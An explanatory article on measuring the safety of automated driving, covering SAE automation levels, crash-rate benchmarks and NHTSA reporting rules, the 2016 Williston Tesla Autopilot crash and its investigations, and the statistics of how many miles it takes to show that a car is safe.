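# Limits of autonomous driving on open roads: real-world verification and the crashes that remain

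## What is a self-driving car, and how is its safety counted?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do all the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. In several American cities, such cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Millions of other cars have more limited automation that steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. Advertisements and news reports often call both kinds "self-driving". As a result, crash counts can mix crashes in which software alone was driving with crashes in which a person was supposed to be supervising.

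### The levels of driving automation

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for watching the road passes from a human to the software. In a chart for the general public, SAE (2021) tells the person at the wheel that they are driving when a Level 2 feature is on, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". When a Level 3, 4 or 5 feature is on, that person is not driving, even though they are in the driver's seat.

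The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, uses the same scale. The definitions below paraphrase those in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives, with full attention |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together, in some circumstances | Drives, with full attention |
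| 3 | Does all of the driving in some circumstances | Takes back control when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all of the driving in some circumstances, with no need for a human in reserve | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Does all of the driving in all circumstances | Rides as a passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. Tesla's Autopilot, which was on during the fatal Florida crash of 2016, is a Level 2 system, as are General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. Waymo, a ride-hailing company that began in 2009 as a Google project, runs Level 4 driverless taxis. Cars with Level 3 systems are very rare and Level 5 cars do not yet exist, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of its research.

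A level describes the role the designers gave the human, regardless of what the human does. A driver who stops watching the road while a driver assistance feature is on still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 0 on the next. Automatic emergency braking does not raise the level, according to SAE International, because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

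Driver assistance creates its own risk because supervising a machine is monotonous, attention drifts, and many drivers trust the system too much, as IIHS notes. A crash at Level 2 may therefore involve both a mistake by the software and a lapse by the driver who should have caught it. At Level 4, no one in the car has to supervise or intervene.

### Operating conditions

Every automated driving system now in service is designed to work only on the roads, at the speeds, and in the weather and places that its developer specifies. Engineers call this specification the operational design domain. A developer might, for example, choose the surface streets of one city (ordinary streets, as opposed to freeways) and exclude snow. If snow falls, the operator has to keep the cars off the road, and a car already on a trip has to reach a safe place and stop.

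Safety figures apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither side of the comparison includes driving in snow. A low crash rate, though good evidence of safety on those streets, is little help in predicting how safe the cars would be on a mountain road in winter.

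### From sensors to steering

Within its operating conditions, the system repeats a sequence of steps many times a second. Suppose a car is approaching a cyclist from behind, and a parked van is ahead of them both.

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, and on many vehicles lidar measures distance and shape with laser pulses. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Suppose the list contains a cyclist moving at 12 miles per hour and a stationary van. Prediction software estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. In this case, the cyclist will probably swing out around the van. Planning software selects a path and speed for the car, which here means slowing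 down and staying behind the cyclist until the cyclist has passed the van. Control software converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration, and corrects small deviations.

Some of these steps rely on learned components, which are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training on many examples instead of from rules that engineers wrote. Learned components handle most of perception and much of prediction. Planning often combines them with written rules, while control relies largely on conventional engineering equations. Some developers train a single large network to cover most of the steps, from camera images to the planned path.

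An early error carries through to the later steps. If the perception software misses the van, the prediction software has no basis for predicting that the cyclist will swing out, and the car may start to overtake just as that happens. Engineers cannot check a trained network against a requirement by reading it, as they can with a written rule, so they find out how it behaves mainly by testing it.

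### Simulator, track and road tests

In a simulator test, the driving software runs in virtual traffic and receives artificial or recorded sensor data. Engineers can repeat one event thousands of times with small changes, such as having a pedestrian step out half a second later.

A track test uses a real car, with real tyres, brakes and sensors, on a closed course. Staff stage the traffic events with dummies, soft targets and other vehicles.

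In a road test, the car drives in public traffic, where nobody controls what the other road users do. At first, a trained person is ready to take over. Later, if the developer judges the system ready, the car drives without one.

China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, requires manufacturers to use simulation, closed-track and on-road testing during development, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The methods complement each other because a simulated result may not hold on a real street (engineers call the difference the reality gap), while a road test may run for years without a particular dangerous event occurring.

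### Crash rates and severity

The basic measure of safety for cars in service is the crash rate, the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. The number of crashes alone is misleading when a fleet is growing. For example, a fleet with 10 crashes in 5 million miles has a rate of 2 per million miles. If it later has 24 crashes in 15 million miles, the count has more than doubled, but the rate has fallen to 1.6 per million.

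Miles per crash is the inverse of crashes per mile, and it is easier to misread. In an example Waymo gives from a published checklist for such studies, one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

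A crash rate also needs a severity level, since "crash" can mean a scraped bumper or a death. The most familiar US rate is based on deaths. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. The 2025 rate is the latest official figure for a full year, though still an estimate. It corresponds to 36,640 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

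NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle* (2026) gives a lower rate, 0.99, for January to March 2026. The first-quarter rate tends to be lower than the full-year rate, so this figure shouldn't be treated as the new annual rate. In 2014, the rate was 0.99 in the first quarter and 1.08 for the full year, according to the tables in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*.

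Less severe crashes are far more common. The table below compares the national death rate with the rates Waymo estimates for human drivers in the areas where its taxis run. The figures in the last column come from simple division.

| Outcome, human drivers | Rate per million miles | About one in every | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 265,000 miles | Waymo, its cities |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 620,000 miles | Waymo, its cities |
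| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 4.8 million miles | Waymo, its cities |
| Death | 0.011 | 91 million miles | NHTSA, whole country |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first three count vehicles in crashes on city streets and the last counts people who died on all American roads. Even so, injury crashes are clearly hundreds of times more frequent than deaths. A fleet can therefore build up solid data on injuries while its data on deaths still rests on very few events or none. Minor crashes are even more frequent, but no good rate exists for human drivers because so many of these crashes go unrecorded.

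### The human benchmark

A fleet's crash rate means little on its own, so researchers usually compare it with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable roads. They build this benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven.

Human crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its researchers use records from the counties where its taxis run, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

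Police records also miss many crashes. Drivers may have no duty to report minor damage, and some don't report larger damage because they want to protect their insurance premiums. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo cites NHTSA's estimate of about 32% for injury crashes. For property-damage crashes, Waymo gives 60% in one passage and 69.7% in another, so any benchmark that includes minor damage is uncertain.

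If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, correcting for them means dividing the reported number by 0.68, which raises the human crash rate by about 47% and makes an automated fleet look better by comparison. Waymo applies such a correction to its benchmark for all injuries and acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each city. It makes no correction to its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments. If police miss some of those crashes too, those benchmarks are too low, and the comparison makes the automated fleet look somewhat worse than it should.

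Crash rates for human drivers and self-driving fleets must also use the same unit. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company records every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair human figure counts crashed vehicles. The national police-reported figures for 2022 that Waymo cites come to 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's record with the rate of 1.9 would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

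The benchmark normally covers all drivers in the area, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A crash rate below it is an improvement on present traffic, but does not show that a car drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in other research, but does not publish a crash rate for one because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

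### What companies must report

The main American source for the automated side of the comparison is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. It requires the companies it names to report certain crashes on public roads if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it. Companies that report late or untruthfully can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

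Under the current version, which NHTSA put into effect on June 16, 2025, a company has five days to report a crash in which:

- someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deploys
- a vehicle needs towing away (automated driving systems only).

Companies must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems, generally where damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage count too if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Companies don't have to file these monthly reports for driver-assistance systems. A car can count as "involved" without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to a collision between others.

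These rules cover many events that a human driver would never report. IIHS researchers found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation on in the reports for 2021 to 2024. They judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary person to have reported them to the police. IIHS notes that the damage threshold introduced in 2025 has reduced this difference but not eliminated it, partly because a light knock can break an expensive sensor and push the repair bill over the threshold.

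Reports on driver assistance have the opposite weakness. The cars are mostly privately owned, and a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. A company whose cars transmit data automatically can report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the figures as representative of all crashes.

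The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Waymo voluntarily publishes its rider-only miles, the miles its cars drive with no human driver aboard. The IIHS researchers could therefore calculate a rate for Waymo, but not for Cruise or Zoox, whose crashes were in the same federal files.

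## What happened in the Florida Autopilot crash of 2016?

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S ran into the side of a semitrailer that was crossing the highway in front of it. The car passed underneath, the trailer sheared off its roof, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla's Autopilot was steering the car and controlling its speed, but it was a driver-assistance system, so Brown was still responsible for braking for the truck.

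The most detailed account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, investigated separately and reached a conclusion that at first seems to contradict the NTSB's.

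### The last seconds before the impact

Brown was driving east on US Highway 27A, a straight road with two lanes in each direction, a wide median and a speed limit of 65 mph. Unlike on a freeway, side roads and driveways open onto it, and traffic can turn across it. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the sun was high and behind the car. The truck came from the opposite direction and turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a local road. Its driver had a duty to yield, and the Florida Highway Patrol later cited him for failing to yield.

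The times below come from the car's own data and from the investigators' survey of the road.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 41 minutes before impact | Brown's trip begins |
| 6.2 minutes before | He turns on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane |
| 1 minute 51 seconds before | He sets the cruising speed to 74 mph, his last recorded action |
| Up to 10.4 seconds before | The two drivers can first see each other |
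| Impact | The car hits the trailer at 74 mph, with no braking or steering |
| 8.4 seconds after | The car hits a utility pole, and the airbags deploy |

The 10.4 seconds is an upper limit. NTSB investigators calculated it by dividing the sight distance, 1,132 feet from a low crest in the road, by the car's speed of about 108.5 feet per second. In the report that closed its own investigation, NHTSA (2017) estimated that Brown should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds. That was still enough time to stop, because a car at 74 mph travels 760 feet in seven seconds, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 0.7 g, stops in about 420 feet.

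A witness driving behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn, and thought the Tesla's driver, Brown, would need to slow down. NTSB investigators found no sign that Brown was tired, drunk or drugged, and no mechanical fault in the car. They concluded that he was not paying attention but could not determine why. The truck driver had used marijuana at some point before the crash, but investigators could not establish whether it had impaired him.

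### Hands on the wheel for 25 seconds

Autopilot measured small turning forces on the steering wheel and treated them as a sign that Brown was paying attention. It could not check where he was looking. Above 45 mph, if it detected no hands on the wheel for one to five minutes, depending on conditions, it displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. If he did not respond, it sounded a chime, then a louder chime, and finally slowed the car to a stop in its lane. Touching the wheel ended the warnings, and a driver could repeat this cycle for the whole trip.

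Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time. It displayed the visual warning seven times and sounded the first chime six times. It never reached the second chime, which means that Brown always responded in time. He therefore met the system's requirements for supervision, even though it once went nearly six minutes without detecting his hands.

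NTSB investigators concluded that steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of a driver's attention, because driving is mainly visual and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at something else. They also concluded that the way Brown used Autopilot indicated overreliance on it and a lack of understanding of its limits.

The other weakness was that Autopilot did not enforce its operating conditions. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. The car could identify the type of road from GPS and map data and used this to limit the cruising speed, but it let the driver turn on Autosteer on any road with adequate lane markings. On US-27A, which has crossing traffic, it would have allowed a cruising speed of up to 90 mph.

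This mattered because a limited-access road has no crossing traffic. If Tesla had restricted Autosteer to such roads, Brown could not have used it on US-27A, where he died in a collision with crossing traffic. He might still have been inattentive without it, but he would have had to steer.

Board member Christopher Hart added a statement about the human side of the design. He pointed out that US-27A is arguably a highway, so the manual's warning was ambiguous, and that very few owners read the manual anyway. He also criticised the name "Autopilot" because members of the public may conclude that they need not pay attention, whereas airline pilots know that they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is on.

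### Why the car did not brake

Two functions could have slowed the car: Autopilot's adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and brakes for slower traffic ahead, and automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not Autopilot is on. Both depended on a forward-facing camera and a radar, and neither responded to the trailer.

The camera system used a chip from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, to identify vehicles. According to NHTSA, the chip did this using a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles. The side of a trailer did not count as a true target. Tom's Guide reported that the cameras may also have been unable to distinguish the trailer's off-white side from the sky.

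The radar had a different limitation because engineers had designed it to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the Tesla. A trailer crossing the road has very little speed along the road, so the car approaches it at nearly the same rate as it would a bridge or an overhead sign. Radar alone cannot easily distinguish a trailer blocking the lane from a structure above it.

Emergency braking required both sensors to agree that there was an obstacle. This rule reduces false alarms, such as those triggered by an overhead sign (Fortune, 2016), but it also makes the system miss more real obstacles. False alarms matter because a car that brakes suddenly for nothing may cause a rear-end crash. Suppose that each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle once in 1,000 situations and misses 5% of real ones, and that their errors are independent. If both must agree, false alarms fall to one in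 a million, but the system misses nearly 10% of real obstacles. At Williston, the car's data contained no indication that the system had detected the truck, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object.

Other manufacturers' automatic braking also had trouble with crossing traffic. A research project sponsored by NHTSA tried to develop tests for automatic braking in crossing-path crashes, but its 2011 report classed them as not validated because no system the project tried could respond reliably. The target was in the sensors' field of view so briefly that systems usually recognised it very late or not at all. After the Williston crash, NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path. The agency also asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking up to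 the 2016 model year, and none said they had designed it to brake for crossing traffic.

### No defect, but a design that contributed

NHTSA closed its investigation, PE16-007, on January 19, 2017. It had found no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or automatic emergency braking, and no incident in which either had failed to perform as designed. People who say that Autopilot "functioned as designed" at Williston mean, as NHTSA did, that the car behaved according to its specification. That specification did not include braking for crossing vehicles, so the car met it even though it drove into one at full speed without braking.

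NHTSA wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed, and that it could take further action later. It also recognised that an unreasonable risk from foreseeable misuse can be a defect, and it judged distractions of more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or even fall asleep, and the agency accepted that the company's warnings and monitoring appeared to have dealt with the unreasonable risk.

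The NTSB adopted its report eight months later and disagreed most clearly on that last point. It said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said in a press release reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* (2017) that the safeguards that should have stopped Brown from using Autopilot on certain roads "were lacking".

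The two conclusions are partly compatible because the agencies had different tasks. NHTSA was deciding whether the evidence justified a recall, while the board was looking for everything that had contributed to the crash. Both agreed that the car could not detect the crossing truck and that Brown should have been watching. They differed on whether the safeguards against inattention were good enough. The record of Brown's trip supports the board, because Autopilot needed constant supervision but ran for 37 minutes while detecting his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

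The board asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions the systems were designed for, and to find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify the restrictions.

### Musk's radar update

Tesla had already announced a technical response in its blog post *Upgrading Autopilot* (September 11, 2016). The company explained that radar had only supplemented the camera, but that in Version 8 of the software it would become a primary sensor that the car could act on without confirmation from the camera. This change addressed the rule requiring the two sensors to agree, which had impeded braking at Williston.

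Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the new version would "very likely" have saved Brown. According to Tom's Guide, he expected the radar to judge a collision highly probable and the car to brake, though he added that nobody could say so with absolute certainty. Fortune quoted him as saying, "There won't ever be zero fatalities, there won't ever be zero injuries."

In the longer version of his remarks published by Electrek (2016), a news site that covers electric vehicles, he predicted that Tesla would eventually have millions of cars driving billions of miles a year, so even an event with a one-in-a-billion chance would happen. If the risk of a death were one per billion miles, about an eleventh of the present US rate, a fleet driving 5 billion miles a year would average five deaths a year. The chance of a year with none would be less than 1%.

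This argument is sound and distinguishes lower risk from no risk, but it does not show that Version 8 lowered the risk. Musk's claim about Brown was a prediction about how one crash would have gone with different software, and nobody could test it on the road that day.

The same update changed how Autopilot monitored drivers. At speeds above 45 mph, it now displayed its first hands-off warning after two minutes, or three minutes if the car was following another vehicle. After three warnings in one trip, it turned off Autosteer until the driver restarted the car or an hour had passed. Brown had received seven warnings, so under this rule he would have lost Autosteer before he reached the truck. But Autopilot still relied on steering-wheel torque to detect the driver's hands. The new limits were also looser than those in a United Nations regulation then pending in Europe, which would require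 a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and deactivation after one minute.

### Another trailer at Delray Beach

On March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of a semitrailer that was crossing a divided highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The car was going nearly 70 mph in a 55 mph zone. As in the Williston crash, it went under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died. NTSB investigators found that neither the driver nor the car's systems took any action to avoid the truck. They again attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation, with Autopilot's design as a contributing factor.

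Nearly three years after the Williston crash, and after a change aimed at this kind of failure, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove into the side of another truck. The crash shows that Tesla had not solved the problem of crossing trailers. It does not disprove what Musk said about Brown, because the Model 3 had newer hardware than Brown's car and the two trucks did not cross in exactly the same way.

Shorter warning intervals could not have prevented the crash either. The driver had turned on Autosteer only about 10 seconds before the impact, so even a 15-second limit would have been too long. The board's 2017 recommendation to prevent the use of Autosteer on roads with crossing traffic would have been more relevant. Monitoring the driver's eyes might also have helped, if the system had reacted within a few seconds.

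### The recall and the Benavides verdict

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all that it had sold there with Autopilot. The recall, number 23V838, was a software update that added controls and warnings to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot again, and its analysis indicated that in certain circumstances the existing controls and warnings were not sufficient to prevent misuse of a system that requires constant supervision.

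This was close to what the NTSB had said about Williston more than six years earlier. A system that "functioned as designed" can still need a recall if its specification does not allow for the way people actually use it.

NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 and simultaneously opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the recall had worked. One of the agency's concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of Tesla's update and drivers could easily reverse it. Drivers who rely too much on Autopilot are probably among the least likely to choose stricter monitoring.

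Courts have also had to decide who is responsible when drivers rely too much on Autopilot. In April 2019, a Model S with Autopilot on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and held the company liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

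Tesla had argued that the driver alone was to blame because he was overriding the cruise control with his foot on the accelerator. The jury's division of responsibility resembles the NTSB's reasoning about Williston, in which a driver's inattention and a design that permitted it both played a part. The verdict settled liability for one crash on the evidence in one trial, so it does not show how often Autopilot causes or prevents crashes.

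### Did Autosteer lower the crash rate?

The Williston crash revealed a failure mode, and the Delray Beach crash showed that it could recur, but neither can establish whether Autopilot raises or lowers the overall crash rate. A system that fails to detect crossing trailers could still prevent a larger number of rear-end crashes, or it could prevent many minor crashes while causing more deaths. Tesla's comparison after Williston, based on one death in about 130 million miles on Autopilot, had the same weakness because it relied on a single death.

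NHTSA wrote in its 2017 report that the crash rate of 43,781 Tesla cars had fallen "by almost 40 percent" after Tesla installed Autosteer, based on mileage and airbag data obtained from the company. Electrek gave the rate as 1.3 crashes with airbag deployment per million miles before installation and 0.8 afterwards. Fortune (2017) reported that the data supported Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and saving lives, and Musk promptly posted the 40% figure on Twitter.

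The comparison in NHTSA's report split each car's mileage into the miles before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. The second group included miles that people drove with Autosteer off, so the comparison did not measure driving on Autopilot. A footnote in the report explained this, but most of the public discussion left it out.

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm, then challenged the calculation itself in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The firm had sued the Department of Transportation for the data under the Freedom of Information Act and received it in November 2018, almost two years after the agency published the figure.

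The firm first reproduced NHTSA's totals of 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. These totals give rates of 1.33 and 0.81 crashes per million miles, a fall of 39%. The arithmetic was correct, but a large part of the mileage was missing.

For many cars, Tesla did not have the odometer reading from when Autosteer was installed. It had only the last reading before and the next reading after, and for some cars at least one of those was missing. NHTSA left out the miles between the two readings. For 14,260 cars with no earlier reading, it counted no miles before installation but still counted 15 crashes from that period. Leaving out miles while keeping the crashes made the crash rates too high, especially the rate before Autosteer.

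The gap is large enough that it could reverse the result. In one group of 8,881 cars, about 59 million miles were missing, 2.6 times the distance that NHTSA had counted before installation. If those miles were split evenly between the periods before and after installation, the overall fall would shrink from 39% to about 21%. If they all belonged to the period before installation, the fall would become an increase of about 17%. Neither calculation includes the missing miles of the 14,260 cars, which would lower the earlier rate further.

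Quality Control Systems Corp. then looked only at the 5,714 cars with complete readings.

| Cars with complete mileage | Airbag crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Autosteer | 32 | 42.0 | 0.76 |
| After Autosteer | 64 | 52.8 | 1.21 |

In these cars, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation. This result is good evidence against NHTSA's claim, but weak evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous. The cars were only 13% of the total and were not a random sample. The data also leave out any car that was destroyed in a crash before it could receive Autosteer, which may make the crash rate before installation too low. The firm itself said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. In its statistical model, cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, the opposite of what one would expect.

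Other changes to the cars complicate both calculations. Tesla had enabled automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning before it released Autosteer, so the cars drove some of the pre-Autosteer miles without those features. Any benefit from them would make Autosteer look more effective than it was. A fairer study would have compared these cars with Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, but NHTSA did not request data on those. By May 2018 the agency was calling its assessment "cursory".

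Insurance records showed a smaller benefit. A 2018 Highway Loss Data Institute study, which the firm cites, found that cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, but found no statistically significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. The study again compared cars by whether they had the feature, regardless of whether it was on at the time.

In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven with driver-assistance systems on. The Standing General Order has since provided data on the crashes but not the miles. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counted nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, about 85% of all driver-assistance crashes in the federal files. He believes that Tesla's systems also drive more miles than any other manufacturer's,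 so the high number does not by itself show a high crash rate. Tesla withholds the crash description in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information, so outside researchers cannot count how many involved a truck crossing the road.

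## How many miles would show that a car is safe?

A self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. Showing that its death rate is 20% lower would take billions of miles. Both figures assume that neither the car nor the roads change during those miles. Comparing injury rates takes far less driving because injuries are much more common than deaths.

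### The 3/n rule

If a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of crash, its true rate of such crashes may still be above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. But the more miles it drives without one, the less plausible a high rate becomes.

The usual calculation treats crashes as a Poisson process, meaning that they happen independently and at a constant average rate of r per mile. The expected number of crashes in n miles is then rn, and the probability of having none is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn is 3. A fleet whose true rate is above 3/n therefore has less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a crash, so statisticians take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate after n crash-free miles. For example, 10 million crash-free miles give an upper bound of one crash per 3.3 million miles.

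The 95% confidence level means that a car with a rate above the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular car has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Calculating that probability would also require knowing how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

If the fleet has had some crashes, similar reasoning gives a confidence interval, the range of true crash rates compatible with the number of crashes. Dividing the figures below by the miles driven converts them to rates.

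| Crashes observed | Expected number compatible with that count (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The top of the 95% confidence interval for a car's crash rate is about 220 times the bottom after one crash, but only 1.5 times the bottom after 100. Because precision depends on the number of crashes, a very safe car needs more miles than a dangerous one to measure its crash rate well.

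### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to the 2013 death rate for human driving, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives 275 million miles. The rate for 2025 was 1.10, so the answer has hardly changed.

*Driving to Safety* converts miles into time using a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, larger than any known at the time, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 mph. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 without a death. By the 3/n rule, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the human rate.

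A safe car can fail this test. A car with a death rate 20% below the human rate has only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Even a car with a rate 80% below the human one has only a 55% chance. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 1 billion miles, human drivers would average 10.9 deaths and the fleet 8.7. The fleet's count would typically vary by about three either way through chance, which is more than the difference of 2.2. Over 11.3 billion miles, the averages are 124 and 99, and the typical variation is about 10. The difference of 25 is 2.5 times the variation, which is large enough to distinguish from chance most of the time.

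Kalra and Paddock calculated the same figure of 11 billion miles with a standard sample-size formula. They required 95% confidence, which limits the risk of approving a fleet that is no better than human drivers, and 80% power, which means that a fleet with the assumed improvement would pass four times out of five. With 50% power, about 5 billion miles would be enough. The table shows their main results, with the driving time for the same imaginary fleet of 100 cars.

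| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no events, that the rate is at most the human rate | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| That the rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

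Halving the improvement to be detected roughly quadruples the miles needed. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, which the imaginary fleet would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

Even these figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that needs decades of testing could end up beating an outdated benchmark. But Kalra and Paddock note that fewer miles might be enough if regulators asked only for evidence that a car was not much worse than human drivers.

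### Tesla's one death in 130 million miles

Tesla mistakenly drew a firm conclusion from a single event, the death of Joshua Brown. In a statement on June 30, 2016, reprinted by the business news site WRAL TechWire, the company said this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with an average of one every 94 million miles for all US vehicles. It also said that Autopilot, with driver oversight, produced a "statistically significant improvement in safety" over purely manual driving.

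The death figures cannot support that claim. With one death observed, the 95% interval for the expected number of deaths runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Over 130 million miles, that means the true rate could be anywhere from one death per 5 billion miles to one per 23 million. Autopilot could therefore be about 50 times safer than the average that Tesla quoted, or about four times more dangerous.

The probability of such a record leads to the same conclusion. At the national average, the expected number of deaths in 130 million miles is 1.4, and the chance of one death or none is 60%. A system with twice the average death rate would still have a 24% chance of one death or none. If Brown had survived and nobody else had died, the upper bound on the death rate would have been one per 43 million miles, still more than twice the national rate.

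CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), published on the day of the statement, included the objection that such a record "is not enough data to allow a meaningful statement". For the same reason, critics could not use Brown's death to show that Autopilot was worse than the average driver.

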